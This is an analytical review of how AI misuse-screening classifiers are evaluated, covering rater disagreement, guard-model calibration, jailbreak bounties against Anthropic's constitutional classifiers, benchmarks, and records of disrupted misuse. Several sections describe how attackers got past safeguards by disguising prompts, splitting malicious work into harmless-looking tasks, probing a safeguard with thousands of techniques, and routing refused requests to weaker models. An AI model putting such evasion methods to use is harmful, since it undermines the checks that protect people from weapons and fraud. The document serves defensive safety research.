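Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that a model lacks the information it needs to judge misuse. A phishing email may mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to open an attachment. The malicious part is the attachment, which the model writing the email has no access to, so the model would have to refuse to write any emails in order to refuse all phishing. Likewise, most of a would-be bioterrorist's questions would concern ordinary synthetic biology.

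They allow a few exceptions for content that is harmful however it is used, such as child sexual abuse material. They originally listed non-consensual intimate images too, but withdrew that example because a model cannot determine whether the person shown has consented.

In his reply, *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen O'Keefe (2024) accepts some of their points but rejects the blanket conclusion. He thinks some safeguards belong in the model and others in the system around it. His objection is about where to intervene, and it is compatible with the claim that a sender's purpose is often not evident from the text.

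Whether missing context makes a request ambiguous in the theory's sense depends on the proportion of attackers among the senders and on the threshold, as the previous section showed. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore a problem for the margin condition when professionals and attackers send the same text in fairly even numbers, or when the threshold is very low. Misuse screens often face both situations.

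### How often raters disagree

For *ToxicChat* (2023), researchers labelled messages that real users had sent to a chatbot. On a trial set of 720 messages, they agreed 96.11% of the time, and 7.22% of the messages were toxic.

Agreement is lower on datasets with more harmful or difficult material. In *WildGuard*, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) had three people label each of 1,725 prompts and replies. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when raters agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree, was 0.55 for harmful prompts and 0.50 for harmful replies. In *AEGIS* (2024), 12 annotators gave each item at least three labels and agreed about 74% of the time. *Aegis2.0* (2025) reports the same figure. Raters for *DisaBench* (2026), a dataset on harms to disabled people, disagreed on 27.2% of 525 pairs of prompts and replies.

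Berlin and Swanda also had people apply their long documents to 392 conversations from HarmBench, a safety benchmark. Three raters were not unanimous on 2.3% of conversations for hate speech, 4.3% for harassment and 30.1% for non-violent crime. For *AgentBoundary* (2026), which tests AI agents that use software tools, four annotators labelled each of 100 groups of test cases and reached 98.6% agreement on whether an agent had misused a tool.

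These figures limit how many items can be near an even split. Suppose that a share p of all possible raters would call an item harmful. Two raters picked at random then disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at least 0.48 if p is between 0.4 and 0.6. The share of items in that range is therefore at most the disagreement rate divided by 0.48. (The last column is a calculation from the published figures. The *WildGuard* row assumes that half the prompts are harmful.)

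| Label | Source | Two raters disagree | Largest possible share with p between 0.4 and 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool misuse | *AgentBoundary* | 1.4% | 3% |
| Hate speech | Berlin and Swanda | 1.5% | 3% |
| Harassment | Berlin and Swanda | 2.9% | 6% |
| Toxic message, real traffic | *ToxicChat* | 3.9% | 8% |
| Non-violent crime | Berlin and Swanda | 20% | 42% |
| Harmful prompt | Rao and colleagues | 22.5% | 47% |
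| Unsafe content | *AEGIS* | 26% | 54% |
| Harm to disabled people | *DisaBench* | 27% | 57% |

The true shares could be far lower, because an average agreement rate doesn't show how disagreement is spread across items. Raters would agree 74% of the time if p were about 0.15 or 0.85 for every item, and the votes would then satisfy even the Massart condition. They would also agree 74% of the time if 52% of items were exact ties (p = 0.5) and everyone agreed on the rest.

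The 8% limit for real traffic is higher than the share of messages that were toxic, so raters could disagree about many of the harmful messages even if few messages overall are doubtful.

### Narrow and broad categories

Raters generally agree more about narrower categories. They disagreed about non-violent crime, which ranges from copyright infringement to drug manufacturing, seven times as often as about harassment. The low disagreement rate for hate speech is weaker evidence because HarmBench has no hate-speech category, so few of its conversations were likely to raise the question of hate speech. In *DisaBench*, agreement was highest for physical harm and stereotyping, and lowest for pity (kappa = 0.09).

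Labellers can disagree even when the potential harm is severe. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) had five language models label replies about drugs, weapons and banned substances from a dataset that has no detailed labelling guidelines. Each pair of models disagreed on 10–20% of the replies.

How ambiguous the labels are also depends on how severe a harm must be before the policy forbids it. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), raters disagreed most often about whether a reply was "not at all" or "mildly" harmful, and almost never chose opposite ends of the scale. Such disagreements hardly affect a screen that blocks only severe harm, but they fall at the boundary of one that also blocks mild harm. An earlier study, *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025), found high overall agreement among 17 raters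 (Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa, was about 0.80), but it counted refusals, which are easy to recognise, as a separate level.

*PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) asked 100 people to rate the harmfulness of 150 prompts, most of them deliberately borderline. The raters disagreed most about prompts of moderate to fairly high harmfulness. One disputed prompt was a request for the objects that the academic literature most often documents in self-harm incidents, which could come from either a researcher or a person at risk.

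### Why raters disagree

Raters can split evenly because half apply one policy and half another, each with complete confidence. Once the developer fixes a policy, this disagreement no longer counts as noise in the theory's sense, but careless labelling and real uncertainty about the sender's intent still do.

Oesterling and colleagues separated some of these causes by fitting a simple set of rules to each rater's labels. They used DICES (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023, *DICES Dataset*). In one part of it, 123 people rated each of 350 conversations in which users tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. Some raters marked a safe reply as unsafe because the user's message was harmful, although their task was to judge only the reply. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, which the policy did not clearly allow or forbid.

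Aroyo and colleagues found that the expert label differed from the raters' majority in 34% of these conversations. In 30%, the expert chose "unsafe" and the majority chose "safe". Raters who mark a reply "unsafe" because of the user's message make the opposite mistake, so that misunderstanding cannot explain most of the gap. These conversations have no single η unless someone decides whose standard applies.

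Other audits found both policy differences and errors. *CourtGuard* (2026) attributes many changed labels in WildGuard's data to policy differences and dual-use cases as well as annotation mistakes. Berlin and Swanda found that when several categories applied to a conversation, their annotators often chose a neighbouring one, and suspect that the rules are too long for anyone to keep in mind. Three language models reading the same rules disagreed about non-violent crime in 84 conversations per 1,000, compared with 301 for the three human annotators.

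At c = 1/2, random labelling errors do limited damage. If each label has a 10% chance of being wrong, the apparent harm probability moves 20% closer to 1/2 but stays on the same side. At c = 0.001, an error rate of only 1% is enough to make a perfectly harmless request look ten times as risky as the threshold allows. (Both figures follow from the definition of η.)

Ratings may not reflect real uncertainty about intent at all. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) told annotators to infer the user's goal from the prompt alone and to assume nothing about motivation that the text did not support. This instruction is sensible for keeping labels consistent, but raters who follow it can agree unanimously about a text that both security testers and criminals send, even if 40% of its senders mean harm.

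Ratings can also overstate the uncertainty. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) discusses an estimate of the Bayes risk based on ratings of the CIFAR-10 photographs. The estimate was higher than a classifier's error rate, which is impossible if the ratings reflect the true η. The raters had seen shrunken pictures, whereas the original labels effectively came from full-size ones.

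### Why ratings cannot verify the margin condition

If raters independently vote "harmful" with probability η, the share of "harmful" votes among k raters estimates η with a standard error of about 0.5/√k when η is near 1/2. The standard error is 0.22 with 5 raters, and reducing it to 0.05 takes 100 raters. According to Aroyo and colleagues, most labelling projects use three to five.

With so few raters, most near-even splits can come from clear items. If 2% of items were exact ties and the other 98% had η = 0.9, five raters would split 3–2 on 62.5% of the ties and 8% of the clear items. Because clear items are far more common, they would account for about 86% of 3–2 splits.

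One can instead estimate the Bayes risk by averaging the minority's share of the vote across items, a method that *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (2022) analyses. Ushio and colleagues prove that this estimate is too low on average, and that the bias is worst for items with η near 1/2. With five raters, their upper bound on the bias is about 0.02 if every η is at least 0.4 from 1/2, but 0.24 if some may be as close as 0.1. A developer would have to know that the classes are well separated before trusting a small estimate. Calibrated classifier scores do not solve this, since a classifier that gives every request the same score can be perfectly calibrated.

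Measuring harm probability by voting is impractical when the threshold is very low, because estimating a probability near 0.001 to within 0.0005 takes about 4,000 raters per request, even if none of them makes a mistake.

Adding more raters would not determine the exponent α, because the margin condition covers every t above zero, however small. Suppose the data can resolve differences in η of 0.05 but no smaller. With α = 1 and C = 20, the condition allows 100% of requests to lie within 0.05 of the threshold, so no result at that scale or above can contradict it. The data cannot confirm the condition either, because some requests may lie exactly at the threshold.

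Ratings can put an upper bound on the share of requests that are ambiguous at a stated scale. This requires many requests as well as many raters. If none of 350 randomly chosen requests is ambiguous, the true share could still be almost 0.9% at 95% confidence. Having 100 people each label 10,000 requests would take about 16,000 hours at 57 seconds per label, the median time in Ferrao and colleagues' project.

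Such a limit would be useful even without knowing α. Suppose at most 8% of requests have η within 0.1 of 1/2, as the *ToxicChat* figure would imply if votes reflected η. With d = 100 and a million labels, the earlier bound for a stream with some ambiguous requests then gives an excess risk of about 0.003, compared with 0.01 at the slow rate. This again assumes that nobody manipulates the inputs.

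### Prompts written to deceive

Few of the texts in these datasets come from someone trying repeatedly to get past a particular classifier. The DICES conversations were attempts to provoke a chatbot. For WildGuard's adversarial prompts, Rao and colleagues used software to rewrite plain requests with two to seven tactics taken from real users' jailbreak attempts. They also dropped items on which no two raters agreed, which removed some of the most doubtful cases.

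Ferrao and colleagues come closer to testing whether prompts that confuse a classifier also confuse people. They selected WildGuard prompts to which a group of classifiers gave an average score between 0.35 and 0.65, and 70% of these were adversarial. Six students labelled them. When two students labelled the same prompt, both chose "completely safe" or both chose "completely harmful" about 40% of the time. Kappa for the two-way label was 0.55, the same as in WildGuard's own test set. Many prompts near the middle of the score range were therefore clear to people, although others were not.

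The students also relabelled 18.7% of the adversarial prompts from "safe" in the original dataset to "harmful", but only 7.0% of the others. Ferrao and colleagues conclude that disguises hide harmful intent from automated labellers more than from people. A developer who relied on the automated labels would have trained a classifier to allow the relabelled prompts.

The WildGuard tests support the same conclusion. Llama Guard 2, an open classifier, had an F1 score of 86 on plain prompts and 46 on adversarial ones. The F1 score combines missed harmful prompts and false alarms into one measure, where 100 is perfect. Rao and colleagues' own classifier, trained partly on adversarial examples, scored 92 on plain prompts and 86 on adversarial ones. Ambiguous labels cannot account for the 40-point difference between the two classifiers on adversarial prompts, because both were tested on the same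 prompts and labels.

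## Controlled tests of screening classifiers

In a controlled test, researchers give a classifier inputs with known labels or pay people to get past it. They can record its scores, its errors and how much work it takes to cause an error, but none of these is the harm probability η.

Tests can, however, check strategic classification theory's prediction that attackers' requests cluster just past the cut-off. Some of these requests land far beyond it.

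### Calibration

A classifier's confidence is the probability it gives to the answer it picks, which is at least 50% when there are two possible answers. The classifier is well calibrated if it is right 90% of the time when it is 90% confident, and so on. The usual measure is the expected calibration error. To calculate it, researchers sort the predictions into bins by confidence, find the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of correct answers, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

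ECE = Σ (n_b / n) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|.

Suppose a classifier is 95% confident on each of 80 requests and classifies 68 of them (85%) correctly. On 20 other requests, it is 60% confident and classifies 12 (60%) correctly. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 10 percentage points and zero. Weighting each gap by its share of the requests gives a calibration error of 0.8 × 10, or 8 percentage points. Overconfidence and underconfidence count equally in this measure.

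Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, measured this error for nine open classifiers on 12 datasets. The classifiers are now old, but few other studies compare calibration with and without an attack. Six of the nine can judge prompts. The table gives their errors on seven ordinary benchmarks, on the plain harmful prompts from one of them (HarmBench), and on a HarmBench set that includes jailbreak prompts, which people or programs write to get past safeguards.

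| Classifier | Average of seven benchmarks | HarmBench, plain prompts | HarmBench, jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 28.5% | 68.1% | 69.3% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 22.9% | 30.3% | 59.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 16.1% | 8.8% | 46.2% |
| Aegis Guard, defensive | 22.7% | 50.5% | 40.4% |
| Aegis Guard, permissive | 22.0% | 59.4% | 54.4% |
| WildGuard | 14.4% | 6.3% | 34.9% |
| Mean | 21% | 37% | 51% |

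The means are calculated from the published figures. The jump from 21% to 51% exaggerates the effect of the attacks, because some of these classifiers did badly on HarmBench even when the prompts weren't disguised. Disguising the prompts made calibration much worse for three classifiers, hardly changed it for one and improved it for two. When the classifiers judged the model's replies instead of the prompts, the average error was about the same with jailbreaks (20%) as on ordinary benchmarks (21%).

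A high calibration error can come from confident mistakes or from too little confidence, but an error above 50% must involve confident mistakes. Too little confidence can produce an error of at most 50%, which happens when a classifier is right every time but only 50% confident. Llama Guard's error was 69%, so in at least one bin its average confidence was at least 69% while more than two-thirds of its answers were wrong.

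WildGuard's 35% has a different explanation. Its F1 score on the same prompts was 92.8, which is possible only if at most 13.4% of its answers were wrong. Overconfidence can then account for at most 13.4 of the 35 points. The rest must come from bins in which WildGuard was right more often than its confidence implied. (Both arguments are calculations from the published figures.)

More recent classifiers are still overconfident. Most read a text and predict a single word, such as "safe" or "unsafe". Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, instead built LLaDA-Guard on a masked diffusion language model, which learns to fill in hidden words anywhere in a text. LLaDA-Guard hides some of the words, estimates how probable they would be if the text were safe and if it were unsafe, and picks the label that makes them more probable.

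LLaDA-Guard's calibration error averaged 8.8% across seven benchmarks, compared with 9.5% for Llama Guard 3, 10.9% for WildGuard and 13.8% for the largest Qwen3Guard model. LLaDA-Guard's average F1 score was 84.9, barely above WildGuard's 84.8. On OpenAI's moderation benchmark, its calibration error was 16%, more than twice Llama Guard 3's.

Lek and colleagues also counted the share of all examples that each classifier got wrong with over 90% confidence. LLaDA-Guard had a low share and Qwen3Guard a substantially higher one. The paper's figures for log loss, which punishes confident mistakes heavily, point the same way. A classifier that always answers "50%" has a log loss of 0.69. LLaDA-Guard's was 0.33, but Llama Guard 4's was 1.69, although its calibration error of 12.7% was unremarkable. Given its other published scores, a loss that high is possible only if it made some errors with more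 than 90% confidence. (This too is a calculation.)

### Misses far from the cut-off

When a classifier confidently labels a harmful request safe, the request's score is far from the cut-off. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) gives a small example. An automated search altered 22 inputs until one classifier accepted them. The 18 that the classifier processed in full scored about 0.01, which made them indistinguishable from ordinary safe inputs.

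Eighteen inputs and one classifier are too few to show how common this is, but they are enough to show that attacks don't always score near the decision boundary. The prediction that they will assumes that attackers can lower their score gradually and know when to stop. A disguise unlike anything in the training data may produce any score. WildGuard's results suggest that other attacks leave a classifier unsure, so a developer should expect both patterns.

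A developer who looks for missed attacks by reviewing requests that scored just below the cut-off will find only the first kind. Lowering the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.3 doesn't catch a request that scored 0.01. Better calibration may not help either. Temperature scaling, a standard correction that Liu and colleagues tested, makes scores more or less extreme without changing their order, so a request that scored lower than most harmless ones still does afterwards.

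### Anthropic's first bounty

Another kind of test measures how much effort people need to get past a classifier. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a strategy that gets detailed answers to most of the dangerous questions in a field, in this case chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 people took an active part and spent an estimated 4,700 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,200 to 7,400. None of their 113 reports showed a jailbreak that got answers to all ten target questions with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards gives.

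However, this prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. Anthropic then built an improved version that raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations. With it, the model refused 95% of a collection of automated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without it. But the bounty hunters had not attacked the improved version, so the report doesn't show that one system can both withstand determined attackers and rarely refuse ordinary users. Anthropic later wrote that a bounty on its first-generation classifiers had produced one universal jailbreak.

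### The successor system

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compared four systems, each of which had faced both red-teamers and real traffic.

The "last generation" system used separate classifiers for the request and the reply, and attackers exploited the separation. The second system replaced both with an exchange classifier, which reads the request together with the reply as the model writes it. This increased the compute used for screening by 50%.

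The third system was a cascade. A small model screened every exchange and sent about 10% of them to a larger model, which made the decision. The small model could tolerate many false alarms because it escalated exchanges instead of refusing them. But it still used about 77% of the cascade's compute, so the final system replaced it with a linear probe. The probe adds almost no compute because it reads activations that the guarded model already produces. It escalated about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the final score was a weighted average of the two outputs, with 55% of the weight on the probe.

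Combining the probe with the larger classifier helps because they tend to make different mistakes. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the probe's scores matched the larger classifier's less closely than two ordinary classifiers' scores matched each other, and averaging the probe's scores with the larger classifier's stopped more attacks than using either alone. But averaging can't catch a harmful exchange that the probe confidently scores as harmless, because the larger classifier never receives it.

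Red-teamers tried to get answers to eight target questions. A "high-risk vulnerability" was an attack that got answers to at least six of them, each scoring at least half as high as an unguarded model's answer. Language models graded the answers using a checklist for each question.

| System | Guarded model | Red-team queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 queries | Traffic refused | Relative cost |
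|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Final system | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The final system's 0.05% refusal rate comes from a month in which it scored live traffic without blocking anything. Anthropic presents this as an 87% drop from the 0.38% in the 2025 report, which came from a different classifier than the "last generation" system in the table. Refusals fell by about a third relative to the last-generation system, and the two intermediate designs refused less than the final one. The 0.05% is a share of all traffic, and some of the flagged exchanges may have been harmful, in which case the false-alarm rate is lower.

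### How much the counts can show

The drop from 1.9 to 0.5 vulnerabilities per 100,000 queries looks large, but it rests on 13 discoveries and one. At the last generation's rate, 198,000 queries would have turned up about four. If the two systems were equally robust, chance would still produce a split at least this favourable to the final system about 15% of the time. Pooling the three newer systems gives 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, against 13 in 695,000, and chance would produce a split that favourable about 4% of the time. The evidence that the newer designs as a group are harder to break is therefore fairly good, but the ranking among them is little more than a guess. (These calculations treat every query as an independent try. Real red-teamers build on their earlier attempts, which makes the evidence weaker.)

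For the last two systems, Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000, and gave participants sample questions with the grading checklists. These changes probably made the red-teamers more effective, so the newer systems may be better than the counts suggest. The guarded models also differed, but Cunningham and colleagues think this matters little for the comparison between the first two systems, because the 2025 work found that robustness depends mainly on the classifier.

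A more serious limit is that a bounty's result depends on who takes part. No participant found an attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions past the two-stage cascade, but experts working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. When participants in a bounty fail within their time and budget, a better-equipped attacker may still succeed.

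Nobody in the bounty found a universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,700 hours. These results date from January 2026 and don't cover the classifiers on newer models such as Fable 5. Anthropic still pays for universal jailbreaks of its deployed systems through its Model Safety Bug Bounty Program.

### Independent benchmarks

Companies rarely let outsiders test their own screens, so independent benchmarks cover products that anyone can buy or download. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) introduced BELLS, a benchmark that sorts prompts by how harmful they are and whether they use a jailbreak. One product, LLM Guard, flagged about 80% of harmful prompts with a jailbreak and 0.2% of those without one. (The paper's summary table appears to have these two columns swapped, judging by the paper's breakdown by type of harm.) General-purpose models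 did better overall than the specialized products when simply asked whether a prompt was harmful.

BELLS includes borderline prompts but leaves them out of its overall score. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, a blog post about the paper, explains that this keeps the score as free of ambiguity as possible. The choice is sensible for ranking products, but the score can't show how common ambiguous requests are.

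Its successor, *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), excluded borderline content from the start and tested 33 systems from 17 developers. On plain requests, the best system, a version of Qwen3Guard, caught 94.9% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the 300 benign ones. With a sample of that size, its true false-alarm rate could still be 1%, 20 times the rate at which Anthropic's final system flagged traffic.

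Disguised requests were harder to screen. Lakera Guard, a commercial product, had the highest detection rate at 95.3%, but it also flagged 81.9% of benign requests written in jailbreak form. Among general-purpose models, newer or larger versions mostly raised fewer false alarms without catching more attacks. For one type of disguise, the median system caught only 11.6% of attempts.

Waibl and colleagues built disguised prompts from requests they had judged unambiguously harmful or benign, so ambiguity can't explain the misses. Such inputs could satisfy even the Massart condition, under which no input is ambiguous, while most classifiers fail on a whole class of attacks. However, the researchers used a fixed set of prompts and did not test attackers who adapt over several turns. They had no real traffic or access to Anthropic's classifiers.

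### Attack effort as a measure

Red-teaming measures how much effort it takes to find a failure. Red-teamers made about 53,000 queries per high-risk vulnerability found in the last-generation system and 198,000 in the final one. The person who found the one high-risk attack on the final system reported that it took 30 hours. Attacks may also make the model's answers worse. Two attacks on older classifiers reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on graduate-level science questions from 74% to 49% in one case and 32% in the other.

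These tests don't measure the margin exponent α, because α concerns ambiguous requests and the policy clearly forbids the red-teamers' target questions. If ambiguous requests became twice as common in ordinary traffic, the margin condition would be harder to satisfy, but the classifier would be no easier to break.

The tests don't give a learning rate either. Sharma and colleagues found that classifiers trained on more data caught more attacks at a fixed false-alarm rate. But the theory's rates describe excess risk, and calculating that requires subtracting the Bayes risk, which nobody knows. The training data were also largely synthetic, not a random sample of real traffic.

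Effort is a useful measure for comparing designs if similar people attack each one under similar rules. But it covers only the effort of finding a jailbreak the first time. A universal jailbreak works on most questions in its field, so anyone who obtains a copy can use it with almost no effort until the developer blocks it.

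## Records of deployed systems

A developer with a live service, unlike researchers running a controlled test, learns which requests are harmful only when someone investigates them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), one of the most detailed public records, covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It includes five cases of biological research that could have aided weapons work, but Anthropic did not establish that anyone meant harm.

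### Five cases in biology

| Work | What the classifiers did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Grant application to enhance the chikungunya virus | Blocked every related exchange | Anthropic banned the accounts; the operator was back within days |
| Planning research on how bird flu adapts to mammals | Blocked such work on stronger models, so the researcher used two weak ones | Ban |
| Grant application on how orthopoxviruses, the smallpox family, evade immunity | Allowed it; Claude Opus 5 drafted it in about an hour | Ban |
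| Catalogue of venom molecules and software to optimise them, with medical aims | Allowed nearly all of it | Ban for evading regional restrictions |
| Computational redesign of toxins for a national research programme | Allowed nearly all of it | Ban for evading regional restrictions |

The same work could lead to a treatment or a weapon. Anthropic describes the people involved as working scientists and does not claim they intended harm. Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the report before its release, called the findings "chilling examples" of state-sponsored activity, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*.

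Information about the sender helped but did not settle the purpose of these requests. The chikungunya application seemed to come from civilian researchers, but they planned to do the work at a military institute, which prompted Anthropic to investigate further. In the toxin case, the researcher told Claude to keep the descriptions of the agents vague in progress reports, which could be concealment or ordinary secrecy about a state project. Even the sender may not know the purpose of the work. Anthropic cites the Soviet weapons programme Biopreparat, where most of the thousands of researchers believed their work was basic or defensive. The harm probability η of such a request can therefore be well away from both 0 and 1 even if the developer knows everything the sender knows.

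These cases are direct evidence that ambiguous inputs exist, at least if "harmful" means contributing to a weapon, but most of them are fairly clear if it means breaking the classifier's policy. Anthropic had designed the classifier to stop novices from getting help with known biological weapons, so it intended the venom and toxin work to be let through.

These cases may not lie near the threshold c, since blocking them is an easy decision when c is very low. Anthropic chose roughly such a threshold for its stronger model Fable 5, which it launched with almost all biology queries blocked. In Anthropic's tests, an August 2026 update cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%. Users should notice the difference mainly on everyday questions, such as how to interpret lab results, while virology and toxicology requests still go to the weaker model.

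Anthropic could issue the two bans for evading regional restrictions without settling what the research was for, because a user's location is a definite fact even when the purpose of the work is ambiguous.

Five cases can't show how common ambiguous requests are, especially since Anthropic chose them because they were notable and says they are not typical misuse. Anthropic also examined 30 days of activity associated with adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable dual-use potential. The count covers only a group already under suspicion, so it doesn't show what share of all traffic such projects make up.

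### Harm that no single exchange reveals

Other cases in the report were ambiguous only because a classifier would have had so little text to judge. One studio ran more than 4,700 AI personas on dating apps that it advertised as fully human. The personas talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. The studio's instructions to Claude resembled those of an ordinary companion app, and Anthropic found that no single exchange showed the deception or how the studio made money from it. Someone who knew about the whole operation would have had little doubt that it was misuse.

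Another user was building malware and a phishing site. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but the safeguards worked less consistently when the user split the job into small tasks that looked like normal web development.

The share of ambiguous inputs therefore depends on what counts as one input. Judging a whole account at once would remove much of the doubt in both cases. It would also leave the developer with far fewer examples to learn from, since thousands of exchanges would become a single example.

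### Error rates in system cards

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a two-stage misuse monitor. A fast classifier picks out conversations about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and a reasoning model then decides whether to block the response. OpenAI tests the monitor on borderline or plausibly high-risk cases from live traffic, conversations that OpenAI's investigators want the monitor to catch, and synthetic examples. These tests are good for finding weaknesses, but they can't show what share of live attacks the monitor stops because they include only attacks that someone has already found or imagined.

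SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested OpenAI's Astra with its safeguards on. The system refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio had marked for refusal and allowed 95.3% of the benign ones. For the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 66.2% and 99%. Astra therefore refused more harmful requests on this test, but also nearly five times as many benign ones. These rates include "soft" refusals, in which the model replies without giving a substantive answer, so they don't describe the classifiers alone.

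OpenAI tested the models' own refusals without the screening classifiers. On ordinary biology prompts, GPT-5.6 Sol responded safely to 94.3% of severe requests and 91.1% of dual-use requests, and Astra to 99.8% and 97.0%. Both models did worse on the dual-use requests, as one would expect if ambiguity causes errors.

This pattern changed with jailbreak prompts. GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 10.3% of severe biology jailbreaks, and 5.8% of those in a category called "high risk". Attacker models had written these prompts to defeat earlier GPT models, so the low scores are weak evidence of how Sol handles ordinary traffic. But they are consistent with the argument that an attacker's best requests are disguised. Astra, which OpenAI had trained against such attacks, refused 98.2% of the severe biology jailbreaks and 97.3% of the "high risk" ones.

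### What a flag means when attacks are rare

Suppose one exchange in 100,000 is an attack, and a screen flags 90% of attacks and 0.05% of harmless exchanges. The latter is about the rate at which Anthropic's newest published classifiers flagged live traffic. (The numbers in this subsection and the next are illustrative.) In ten million exchanges, the screen would flag 90 of the 100 attacks and about 5,000 harmless exchanges, so only about 1 flag in 57 would be an attack.

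Better detection would hardly raise the share of flags that are real attacks. Even if the screen caught every attack, only 1 flag in 51 would be real. Cutting the false-alarm rate by a factor of ten would raise the share to about 1 in 7.

The average flagged exchange in the example has a harm probability of 1.8%. Blocking it makes sense if missing a harmful exchange is at least 56 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, which is plausible for biological weapons. Banning the sender makes much less sense, since banning everyone after one flag would remove about 56 innocent users for each attacker.

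When attacks are rare, the training labels also become less reliable. Suppose reviewers check every flag, recognise all 90 attacks, and mistake 2% of the false alarms for attacks. They would then label about 100 harmless exchanges as attacks, so more than half of the "confirmed" attacks in the next training set would be harmless.

### Misses leave no label

In the logs, an attack that passes the screen looks like any other allowed exchange. If reviewers correctly confirm 90 attacks in those ten million exchanges, they can't tell from the log whether the screen caught 90% of 100 attacks or 50% of 180.

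Finding no attacks in a random sample of allowed exchanges is only weak evidence that a screen missed few. With a sample of 100,000, reviewers who never make a mistake would find no attacks about 90% of the time if the screen had missed 10, and about 41% of the time if it had missed 90.

Developers discover some misses in other ways. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page, leads come from detection tools, the enforcement team, intelligence partners and open sources. For example, classifiers didn't block the orthopoxvirus application, but the account logged in through proxies it shared with a banned group of accounts. The known misses are therefore a skewed sample. All five biology cases involved people hiding their location, and a researcher who asked the same questions from an ordinary account in a supported country would have been much harder to notice. Investigators have even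 less to work with when a customer has zero data retention, an arrangement under which the provider keeps no transcripts. The platform in the chikungunya case used such a service.

Persistent attackers also distort the record. If an attacker sends 50 versions of a request that the screen blocks and a 51st that passes, the record contains 50 detections and one miss. The detection rate is then 98% by request but zero by attacker, because the attacker eventually got through.

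The distortion may be worst near the cut-off, where a test of the margin condition needs good data. Reviewers usually see requests that scored just above the cut-off and seldom see those just below it. If attackers edit their requests until they pass, harmful requests move from just above the cut-off to just below it. A developer who assumed the two groups were alike would underestimate the harm probability of the requests the screen allows.

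### Bunching at a known cut-off

Strategic classification theory predicts this kind of bunching, and economists have observed it where people knew the rule. Adriana Camacho and Emily Conover (2011), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, studied a poverty score that Colombia used to decide who qualified for welfare programmes. Interviewers recorded details such as each household's housing and schooling, and a formula turned them into a score from 0 to 100. Households scoring below 47 qualified for many of the benefits.

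Camacho and Conover counted the households that received each score over time. Without manipulation, the count should change smoothly around the cut-off of 47. In the late 1990s, when local officials obtained the formula, a sharp drop appeared at the cut-off, with many more households just below it than just above. The drop was larger where mayoral elections were more competitive, which suggests that some officials changed scores to win votes.

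The cut-off existed before officials had the formula, but the sharp drop appeared only afterwards. Hiding the rule seems to have prevented this form of cheating for a while. Secrecy should protect a misuse screen less, because an attacker can send as many requests as his resources allow and find out almost at once whether each one passes. Anthropic caught an AI lab doing this to a different safeguard, which keeps Claude's reasoning hidden so that competitors can't train their own models on it. The lab sent more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique. Most failed, and the lab used the ones that worked in a larger campaign.

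Such a search does not necessarily produce a cluster of scores just past the cut-off. Colombian officials could calculate the score and stop as soon as it was low enough, but an attacker who learns only "blocked" or "allowed" cannot do this.

An attacker can also switch to another model instead of trying to pass the screen. The operator in the chikungunya case built a fallback that sent requests Claude would refuse to a competitor's model, and the bird flu researcher worked with weaker models that had fewer safeguards. In the theory's terms, both found an easier option than rewriting their requests. Those requests no longer appear in the screened traffic, but they are just as harmful.

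A developer could look for bunching in its own logs. Scores from a trial without blocking, like Anthropic's month-long one, give a baseline from before anyone has a reason to respond. If scores start to bunch just below the cut-off after blocking begins, users are probably adjusting their requests. This test is an inference from the Colombian study, and it would miss attackers whose disguised requests score close to zero.

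### Traffic that bypasses the screen

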